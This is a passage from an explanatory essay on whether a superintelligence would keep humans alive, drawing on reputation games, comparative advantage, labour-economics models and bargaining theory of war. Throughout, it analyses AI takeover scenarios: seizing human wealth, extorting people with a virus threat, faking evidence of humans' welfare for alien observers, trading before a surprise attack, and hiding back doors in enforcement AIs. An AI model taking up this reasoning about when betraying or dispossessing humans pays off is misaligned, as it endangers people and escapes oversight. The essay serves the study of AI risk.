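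Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a small doubt about the chain's motives can make its reputation matter again. Suppose the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys price wars, and each would lose as much in a war as it would gain if the chain tolerated its shop. In their equilibrium, the first 97 competitors stay out, because even an ordinary chain would fight an early challenger so that later ones would think it might enjoy fighting. If the competitors think the chance is only one in a million, the first 81 still stay out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion using models with more of the detail of real industries.

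Doubt about whether a player is honest by nature can have the same effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This gives an indifferent AI a reason to act like an honorable one, but only until the game is nearly over. Until then, the two would have identical records.

The competitors also have to see how the chain acted in earlier towns and treat that as evidence of how it will act in theirs. If they thought its conduct elsewhere had nothing to do with them, the chain would have no reason to fight. Likewise, a superintelligence's treatment of humans affects its reputation only if observers take it as evidence of how they would be treated themselves.

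Even if superintelligences watch how each of them behaves, they could settle on a norm that protects humans or one that protects only superintelligences. What economists call the folk theorem holds, roughly, that patient players who can watch one another can sustain almost any pattern of behavior that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. Superintelligences could force humans down to nothing, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that humans would be treated well.

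### When people can no longer punish

An AI has reason to care about its reputation with people while they can still switch it off or stop buying its services. The law professor Peter Salib told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that reputation works best in small, close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Larger economies rely on courts to enforce promises between strangers. Salib also accepts that an AI with nothing to fear from people would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma with them. People might notice its betrayal immediately, but *m* would still be zero because they couldn't punish it.

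The history of US treaties with Native American nations is a partial precedent. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) used software to compare the wording of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and rank them by how much they demanded of the Native nations. He found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to those nations. They changed little in 1871, the year historians often single out, when the president lost the power to negotiate such treaties.

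The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney found a later shift from treaties to fighting. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. They link this to the standing army the government established during the Mexican War. Until then, settlers had more reason to negotiate because they mostly did their own fighting, sometimes with help from a local militia.

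The United States broke treaties as well as imposing harsh ones. The Cherokees had adopted American farming methods and a system of government similar to the American one, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other Native American nations became less willing to take American offers seriously and the wars against them became more costly.

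Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that the prospect of a worse reputation did not stop the colonizing powers from betraying people who could no longer threaten them. Those powers had no spotless reputation to lose. Both accounts may be right. Settlers gained the land while others bore much of the cost of the wars, so perhaps nobody compared the total gain with the total loss. A single superintelligence would make that comparison, but once it controlled Earth, it would have no other nations here to negotiate with.

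The East India Company's rise in Bengal also fits the pessimists' account. It offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become the province's ruler. Soon afterwards, the company itself effectively ruled Bengal.

Stronger parties have often taken less than they could. Some European powers mostly kept their treaties with Native American nations. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), another interview by Filan, Assadi points out that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility and that the Mexican city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands and titles until 1948, after the British had left India.

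Such cases show that conquest does not always lead to total dispossession, but they are weak evidence that conquerors held back to protect their reputations. Assadi says the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because the country was easier to run through a family that people already recognized. He also says the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, but dropped the plan when an adviser, Yelü Chucai, suggested taxing the Chinese instead. In both cases, the conquerors spared people who were useful to them. Assadi's clearest example of total dispossession that benefited the conquerors is Tasmania, where the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with.

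### Would other AIs object?

People who can't punish a superintelligence might still benefit if other AIs would punish it for mistreating them. Assadi thinks other AIs would, because they would want to protect property in general. His example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because people everywhere would wonder whether their own property would be taken next, and would stop working and investing.

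The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Society could kill its retirees to avoid supporting them, but people would then find it easier to organize against the next group, and everyone would have more to fear. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares humans in an age of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. These retirees have few skills to offer, so it matters most that the locals respect their property.

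Assadi imagines a future in which AIs of differing ability earn wages and own property. The weakest expect newer models to make them obsolete, as AIs have already done to humans, and they want to keep their savings when that happens. If the strongest AIs robbed the humans, weaker ones might refuse to keep working on the same terms. Filan objects that the strongest could kill the weaker ones and use their computers to run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, and that small models may always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs.

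Simple algebra suggests how strong the fear of being next has to be to deter AIs from seizing human wealth. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose also that the precedent would create a probability *q* that an AI later loses everything in the same way. On average, that AI would be left with (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times its original wealth, so it should refuse whenever *q* is greater than *h*.

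If humans own 1% of everything, a 2% chance that an AI's own property would be seized next is enough to deter it from taking theirs, but if they own 95%, the chance would have to be above 95%. By this reasoning, humans would be safest when they had little worth taking. Any collapse in production after the seizure would give the AIs a further reason to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the opposite extreme in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the same online supplement as their discussion of treaties. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with the options written on it. They predict that humans would end up with nearly all the power, though they don't claim to know when or how. The algebra gives the same result, since *h* is close to 1 in such a city. The humans might not bother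 to rob mice who owned a thousandth of the city and made no decisions. But humans own nearly everything today, so they would be a tempting target for AIs that became powerful before they became rich.

### The hen's eggs

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that robbing humans would frighten other AIs. People who see a farmer take eggs from his hens don't conclude that he is a thief. Likewise, AIs could respect one another's property while taking whatever humans had, without being inconsistent. If they could inspect one another's minds, as programs can read each other's code, they wouldn't need to judge each other by how they had treated humans.

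We learn nothing about the man's honesty from his taking eggs from hens, because honest people do that too. Suppose half of all AIs would rob weaker AIs and the other half would never rob another AI. If both kinds always rob humans, seeing an AI rob a human leaves the chance that it is dangerous to other AIs at 50%. But if 90% of the dangerous kind and only 30% of the safe kind would rob humans, the chance rises to 75%, and weaker AIs have good reason to be alarmed. The hen example therefore applies to AIs only if trustworthy ones would rob humans as readily as dangerous ones. The folk theorem allows a norm under which they would, but it also allows one under which robbing humans counts as theft.

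Assadi expects the second norm because AIs will start out inside the human system of property and come to depend on it. He compares humans to an ice cream seller on a beach, who knows very little about how Amazon works but whose property Amazon leaves alone. Hens have never been owners in such a system, and taking eggs from a neighbor's hen is theft only because the neighbor is an owner. It would therefore help humans if AIs had a stake in human property, for instance as lenders or business partners.

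But a system can protect its stronger members without protecting all its original members. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, Grace warns that a clear boundary makes a group easier to rob. If a majority robbed one of many overlapping groups, nobody would know where the robbery would stop. If AIs robbed humans, the line between humans and AIs might look like an obvious place to stop, which would lower *q* for every AI. She thinks people would be safer among a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under the same laws.

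Filan says that most people who work on AI risk still aren't vegetarians, though someone who expects superintelligence might spare pigs in the hope that AIs would follow the same rule and spare humans. Assadi answers that animals don't respect a rule against killing either. He adds that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know from the start that stronger ones are coming. Even so, the example gives the pessimists some support, because one person's diet has almost no effect on what AIs will do, and a weak AI might think that its refusal to rob humans would have just as little effect on stronger AIs.

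It is also uncertain how well AIs will be able to read each other. Assadi notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that if two AIs built a third to enforce an agreement, one of them could hide a back door in it. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* adds that an AI that let a stranger inspect its mind would reveal its weaknesses, and that the stranger might be good enough at deception to look trustworthy anyway. AIs that couldn't read each other well would have to rely more on one another's past behavior. This helps humans only if the AIs consider how others have treated humans, and they might consider only whether others have dealt honestly with AIs.

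None of this protects humans from a single AI that is stronger than all the others together. Yudkowsky and Soares think one might well emerge, or that several AIs might combine into one. Assadi agrees that such an AI would not need to preserve the existing economy. He thinks the main route to such an AI is a sudden, software-driven jump in ability, which he gives only a 5–10% chance.

### Aliens as a later audience

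An AI with no equals on Earth might still meet some elsewhere. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that far more powerful agents probably exist, that they may have norms, and that a newcomer would have a selfish reason to respect those norms. He is discussing what kind of superintelligence people should build, but an indifferent AI would have the same reason. Nobody knows whether such norms would protect an AI's makers, and Bostrom warns against assuming that they match what seems fair to us.

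Even a small chance of punishment might be enough to make the AI spare humans. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of meeting an equal, a 1% chance that the equal could find out what happened to humanity, and a 1% chance that the equal would then care enough to punish it. If the punishment would take away 1% of the AI's resources, its expected loss from killing humans is one part in ten million. That is about 6,000 times what it would lose to the expansion of the universe by waiting a month to keep people alive.

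These probabilities are invented, and the AI would also have to consider aliens who preferred it to kill humans. Some might see living humans as a threat, and others might prefer to deal with ruthless AIs. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* also raises the possibility that humans would matter as little to aliens as honeybees have mattered to human diplomacy. But it mentions Australia's opposition to Japanese whaling too, which shows that one power sometimes objects to how another treats a weaker species.

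If most AIs spared their makers, an AI would earn no special trust by doing so, but killing them could still make others wary of it. Similarly, a job applicant proves very little by arriving sober for an interview, but will probably not get the job if they arrive drunk. So it may not matter if keeping humans alive would take too few resources to prove much about the AI, which is a concern the essay raises.

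*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes that people recruit this audience by radio. They would warn distant civilizations that a dangerous AI might soon come from Earth, and ask them to treat it better if it had treated its makers well. If people aimed the message at the Andromeda galaxy, the AI would have to wait about five million years to learn that nobody there had answered. Critics reply that the signal would need an enormous amount of energy, and that any aliens already watching Earth wouldn't need the warning. A defender compares it to shouting out of a window that Jack is about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether the police are outside.

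The reputation argument requires the AI to predict its alien observers, who must care how it treated humans and be able to punish it. They must also be able to tell whether the humans are really alive and well. Humans don't have to predict or verify anything about the AI. The AI might fake the evidence, but this would save it only about one part in 60 billion of its resources. If exposure would mean losing 1% of its resources, faking would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below about one in 600 million, and the AI would have to guess the abilities of observers it had never met. It could more safely keep a small number of real humans in a reserve, though whether that was enough would depend on what the observers thought an AI owed its makers.

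## Does comparative advantage mean a superintelligence would trade with humans?

Trade could give a superintelligence a reason to keep humans alive even if nobody else ever learned how it treated them. The argument rests on the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Yudkowsky thinks optimists misuse the law, but he gives a good example of it in MIRI's essay on sunlight. Two countries make hot dogs and buns, and Freedonia is faster at both:

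| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, for a total of 26, and Sylvania spends 30 and 20, for a total of 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries eat as much as before and work less.

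Both countries gain because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, but Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it needs for one. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs even though it makes them more slowly. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off, and in Yudkowsky's example the price is two buns.

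### What the law assumes

Ricardo's law proves that both parties can do at least as well by trading as by staying on their own, but not that trading is the best thing either could do. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that comparing trade with self-sufficiency makes sense only if each party is free to refuse and be left alone. In Ricardo's version, a country that turns down an offer goes back to supporting itself. Suppose instead that the dictator of England conquers Portugal and puts everyone there to work. People who refuse may die. The dictator still gains by giving each country the work it is relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese gain depends on what he wants.

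The law of comparative advantage assumes that both parties go on existing whether or not they trade, that each keeps its land and other resources, and that neither can force the other to work. It also assumes that the number of workers is fixed and that making a deal takes almost no resources.

The time and effort of arranging a trade can outweigh the gain. Freedonia saves only one hour out of 26, so it wouldn't trade if negotiation and shipping took longer than that. An AI would have to explain a job to people, wait while they did it and check the result. Even if people could talk to ants, as Grace imagines, they would hire ants only if the work were worth more than the trouble of organizing it.

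Trade has one major advantage over a promise. If people hand over their goods only when the AI pays, they just need to be able to check that it has paid and keep the goods if it hasn't. They don't have to predict what it will do next year or find out what its real goals are.

### When a worker can't earn a living

A worker can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a farmer who has a horse, a tractor and three acres to plow each day, and can hire out spare capacity for transport. In a day, the horse can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and the tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plow, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10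 ton-miles.

The horse costs $4 a day to keep. If hauling pays 50 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $5 a day, and the farmer will keep it. If more tractors appear and the rate falls to 30 cents, the horse earns $3 and the farmer is better off without it, even though its comparative advantage in plowing hasn't changed.

Real horses did well out of new technology for a long time. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, yet demand for horses held up because people shipped far more goods. Railways took work from horses at first, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 to one between 1830 and 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the US horse population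 grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920.

Then engines became good enough to replace horses at nearly everything. The US horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, so horses became cheaper to feed during the decline. But a horse also needs a stable and someone to care for it, and tractors did not make those cheaper.

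Displaced workers may usually have found new jobs, but no law of economics guarantees that they will. Economists often argue that they always will, because machines lower prices and consumers spend what they save on something else. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) points out that this reasoning applies just as well to the oats and apples that horses ate. Horses still did not find new work when machines replaced them.

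Most displaced horses escaped slaughter. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, about 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and the share stayed below half even at its peak. One reason was that many farmers were fond of their animals, a fondness that an indifferent AI would not have for humans.

### When the land is worth more without the worker

Keeping a worker alive also means leaving them land and energy that somebody else could use. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human gets them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

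Both gain from the trade, in line with Ricardo's law. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human used. The trade saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the human's energy would gain it 10,000. If the AI would lose only this trade by failing, it should attempt the theft whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky says the same of European colonists, to whom Native Americans' labor was not necessarily worth more than the land Native Americans held. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* replies that Europeans could have grown richer by trading and leaving the land alone. But they might have grown richer still by taking it, and Ricardo's law doesn't rule that out.

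People can also lose resources without anyone breaking the law. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith, a well-known optimist about human work, warns that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford food. He cites the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes go short. Historians think growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

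A rough calculation illustrates how badly AIs might outbid people for land. A hectare of good farmland might feed ten people, whose bodies run on about 100 watts each. Covered with solar panels instead, it might produce 150 kilowatts on average. A reader of *What about the horses*, an essay by the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, asks what would happen if AIs better than the best humans at everything ran on 10 watts each. The hectare could then support either ten people or 15,000 AIs, so each person would have to produce as much value as 1,500 AIs to pay the rent.

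People who owned the hectare could rent it to the AIs and live very well on the income, provided that the AIs paid and that food was still being grown somewhere.

### Scarce computing power

Smith is optimistic because of a different shortage, that of computing power, which AIs need in addition to energy and humans don't need. If chips limit the number of AIs, the AIs will have more valuable work to do than many of the jobs people do now.

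He imagines that a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI practices medicine, the human does something worth less than $200, and together they produce less than $1,200. If the AI does engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. It is therefore better to use the AI as an engineer, even though it is five times as productive as the human at medicine.

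The human doctor's pay depends on what it costs to hire the AI. A patient would choose the human if the $200 benefit, minus the human's fee, was at least as large as the $1,000 benefit minus the AI's fee:

| Price of the AI's time | Most the human can charge |
|---|---|
| $1,000 or more | $200 |
| $900 | $100 |
| $800 or less | nothing |

So the argument works as long as enough AIs have something much more valuable to do. Smith expects this to last however many AIs there are, because more abundant AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the value of the AIs' best uses. He adds that computing power is hard to expand, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

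An article on Econlib from May 2026 also predicts that chips will stay scarce. Chip designs now have gate spacings of about 48 nanometers, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometers, so the article puts the remaining room for improvement in density at 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and the number of transistors on a flat chip rises with the square of that ratio, so the limit may be much further away.

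### Workers that can be copied

Critics think Smith underestimates how quickly the supply of AIs could grow. One of Tabarrok's readers observes that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and several hundred thousand dollars, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. Copies still need chips, but Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open ones.

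The price of a given piece of AI work has also been falling quickly, even as demand has grown. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that cost $800 in computing would cost about $5 two years later. Smith could reply that these AIs still can't do most human jobs, and that the price might stop falling once they can.

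Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages might end up if AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, AI takes on every kind of work the economy needs to keep growing. People may still do some of that work too, or do jobs the economy could grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. Nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of getting the same work from a computer, so that cost caps wages.

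Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, though they stop rising with the economy and labor's share of income shrinks towards zero. In a competitive economy like the one he describes, workers as a group can't earn less than they could produce by themselves, because they could stop dealing with the AIs and work for one another. But to do that they would need land, energy and tools, so the argument assumes, as Ricardo's does, that they would be left alone to use them.

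### How people differ from horses

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) argued that human work would keep some value even if AI could do any human job. Readers brought up horses, and he replied in *What about the horses* with several reasons why people should do better than horses did.

Tabarrok's first reason is that AIs are unlikely to be perfect substitutes for people. Economists call two kinds of worker perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every job. To meet that definition, an AI that could replace ten programmers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even people with and without college degrees aren't perfect substitutes for each other. As long as the rates differ, having more AIs increases how much an extra person can add to production. By contrast, he thinks engines were better than horses by about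 the same factor at everything.

Critics doubt this, since horses can steer themselves, find their own food and reproduce. In the farming example, the tractor was five times as good as the horse at plowing and ten times as good at hauling, and it still replaced the horse. Tabarrok himself accepts that people could produce more and earn less if AI made their products cheap enough.

His stronger argument is that people, unlike horses, can learn to use new technology such as tractors. Farmers still earn a living even though food has become much cheaper, because each of them now produces much more.

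Whether this continues depends on how much of the new equipment goes to people. In a model from the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, investors choose between tools for people and machines that run by themselves. When the automatic machines improve, investors move money into them, and people have less equipment to work with. If equipment earns a third of the income in human production, wages fall unless the technology people use improves at least a third as fast as the automatic machines. If the machines improve by 10% a year and people's technology by 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years.

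Tabarrok's last reason is that people own the AIs and will spend part of the proceeds on things other people make. Albrecht develops this idea. Suppose 85% of all spending goes to goods and services produced entirely by AI, and at least 30% of the rest goes to human workers in fields such as elder care, surgery and live performance. Labor would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. If labor receives 60% today, total pay would match today's level once the economy had grown about 13-fold.

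Albrecht takes seriously a counterargument from Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing new goods that compete for people's money. Coca-Cola once had half the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, partly because there are so many other drinks. Albrecht answers that people have consistently bought more services from one another as they grew richer.

Other economic models disagree about wages mainly because they make different assumptions about how easily AI can substitute for people. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AIs as a huge number of extra workers. In a standard model where capital earns a third of income, multiplying the workforce by 1,000 without adding buildings or machines cuts wages to a tenth of their previous level. More investment would eventually bring wages back up, and Barnett accepts that faster invention could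 raise them further. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for people but rise if the two complement each other strongly enough. Labor's share of income falls in both cases. The economist Anton Korinek, in a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse.

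### Would the AI miss us?

These economists all ask what people will earn while they own the AIs, or at least while somebody enforces their rights. That is a separate question from whether an AI that had seized power would let people live, but the two are easy to confuse. For example, Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, introduce Restrepo's paper by asking whether an AI would want to keep humans around.

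Restrepo's equations suggest that a superintelligence would have little reason to trade with humans. In his model, long-run output is the value of the economy's computing power plus the value of what people add, and people's wages equal what they add. The owners of the computing power therefore receive the same income however many people there are, so an AI that owned all of it would lose no income if everyone else disappeared.

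The same thing happens to Freedonia if it is very large. It keeps making both goods whatever Sylvania does, and its own costs set the price at 2.25 buns per hot dog. Sylvania gets its 30 buns for 13⅓ hot dogs and works only 43⅓ hours. The Freedonians who trade with Sylvania work 26 hours, the same as they would without trade. A small country gets the best possible terms from a very large one, but only because the trade hardly matters to the large one. A single superintelligence could insist on a better price, but it couldn't gain more than people's work was worth to it.

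Eventually, human labor would be worth very little to a superintelligence. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then add less than one part in 10²⁶, even if the AI got all their work for free. Even a month's delay to keep Earth livable would lose it far more. People would be worth much more to it early on, before it had enough robots to run mines and factories without them. Trade might therefore delay a betrayal without preventing one.

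Smith has become more worried about AI since 2024, though for other reasons. When he reposted his essay on jobs in 2026, he stressed that he had only called good jobs possible, and that he favored some limit on the land and energy data centers could use. He also noted that the essay assumed humans would still own the AIs. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he now put the chance of extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10%, roughly ten times his earlier estimate. His main fear is that somebody will use AI to design a deadly virus.

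He has not changed his mind about superintelligence itself. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he expects an AI that could run the physical world by itself to see peaceful coexistence as a better long-term bet than genocide, partly because smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This is a prediction about how such an AI would think, and comparative advantage does not support it.

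People might also live without working. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but that most people will become much richer because of their investment income. Investors don't need a comparative advantage in anything, but they do need the AIs to keep paying them.

People can trade with a superintelligence without reading its mind, so the usual objection about prediction is weak here. But they can't hold out for a fair price unless something stops the AI from taking what they have. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people who already have such protection, but gives no extra security to people who don't.

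## Would it gain more from a settlement than from taking everything?

Some optimists accept that a superintelligence could try to take everything people have, but still expect it to hold back, because fighting uses up resources and might fail. If both sides would rather divide the prize than fight over it, they should be able to reach a settlement.

### What people could demand

The basic argument comes from the study of war between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, a set of splits called the bargaining range.

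Suppose an AI would win a war against humanity with probability *p*, and its losses from fighting would equal a share *c* of everything at stake. Fighting is worth *p* − *c* to the AI, so people can demand at most the rest, 1 − *p* + *c*. This is the AI's chance of defeat plus its losses from fighting.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of the war to the AI | Most that people can demand |
|---|---|---|
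| 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | one part in a billion | one part in a billion |

These are upper limits. People who expected to die in the war would accept almost anything better, and an AI that knew this could offer them far less.

Still, a tiny share might be enough for people to survive on. By waiting a month to keep Earth livable, the AI would lose only about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach. If it saw even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a war, people could in principle demand 60 times that share. But leaving people alive might also be risky, and people could bargain only with the extra risk of fighting over settling.

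People would also need a much larger share of the resources available at the start than of those available later. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, everyone alive today would occupy about 4% of Earth's land, and a fast-growing AI might want that land most before it had any industry in space.

A settlement can also amount to extortion. An AI able to release a deadly virus might agree not to in exchange for half of everyone's property. Both sides would prefer this to an epidemic, so it falls within the bargaining range, but the AI could demand more the next day. As defeating people became easier, it would have to offer them less, until it offered only a painless death to those who didn't resist. And if an AI could profit from releasing the virus secretly but would lose everything by making the threat openly, it wouldn't negotiate.

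### Why they might fight anyway

Fearon asks why states go to war when some settlement would leave both better off. One reason is that each side knows things the other doesn't. If both players in his example are sure they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, after costs, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing a good plan may ruin it.

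Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not explain its plans to Russia without making them less likely to work. An AI that had found a way to defeat humanity would have the same problem, because describing its method would help people block it.

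Fearon's other main reason applies even if both sides know everything. Suppose people and an AI have one unit of resources to divide each year, and both value next year's resources at 95% of this year's. This year and all later years are then worth 20 units in total. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war now but will have a 90% chance from next year on. People would lose one unit by fighting, even if they won.

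If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 20 − 1, or 17 units. If they wait, the AI can demand 95% of everything from next year on, because people could by then expect no more than the remaining 5% from a war. Even if the AI lets them have everything this year, they get only about 2 units in total.

Under a better deal, the AI would leave people 87% every year, giving them 17.4 units and itself 2.6. A war now would bring it less than 2. But by next year the AI could get 95% just by threatening war, so it would have no reason to settle for 13%. People fight now because they can foresee this.

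Fearon's general condition for such a war is

*δq* − *p* > *k*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *p* is the rising side's chance of winning now, *q* is its chance later, *δ* is the weight on next year, and *k* is the cost of the war to the declining side. In the example, the left side is 0.755 and the right side is 0.0025.

Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. Before the First World War, Russia might have wanted to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise after the Russian army had grown.

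Powell (2006) traces several such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A slow shift is less likely to cause a war. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 10% to 10.7% in the first year, it could persuade people not to attack by letting them have everything that year. However, its demands would keep growing with its strength, so people could avoid a war and still end up with almost nothing.

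The rising side can also prevent a war by limiting its own strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI might let people keep control of the computers it ran on, though people would have to verify that it had no others.

### Many small bargains

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein look for a way around unenforceable promises in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They mainly consider AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a war. Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. It therefore has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to strike before it does. In this table the AI's payoff comes first:

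| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

Giving the AI a right not to be deleted might make a settlement stable, but only for some payoffs. People could make the AI work for them and treat it well enough that it got 1,500 and they got 3,500. The AI would accept because rebelling would get it only 1,000. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to prevent a rebellion, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 that peace was worth to them. No version of the right would then produce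 a stable arrangement. The AI would also suspect that people might later withdraw the right, because everything the AI gained from it would come out of people's share.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might, for example, agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could easily enforce that contract, but a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

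This calculation makes two doubtful assumptions. First, it sets an attacker's total at 5,000 whatever the attacker has already earned. A real AI could trade for years, keep the profits and then attack, so only future trade can restrain it. Second, the calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, but one that trades once a year would prefer to attack if it discounted the future by more than 0.06% a year.

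Even if trade is valuable enough, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. If future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should keep trading only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If future trade is worth 10,000, that limit rises to about 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant rights early, while they could still exploit AIs safely, to show that they intend to cooperate. This might convince the AI, but people would learn little from it about the AI's intentions.

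Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one group have cheaply replaced everything the other produced.

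### When rights make the AI stronger

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human work becomes worthless to the AI, if the AI's scarcest resource is something people also need, such as energy, or if the AI can win a war while losing almost nothing. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that strong.

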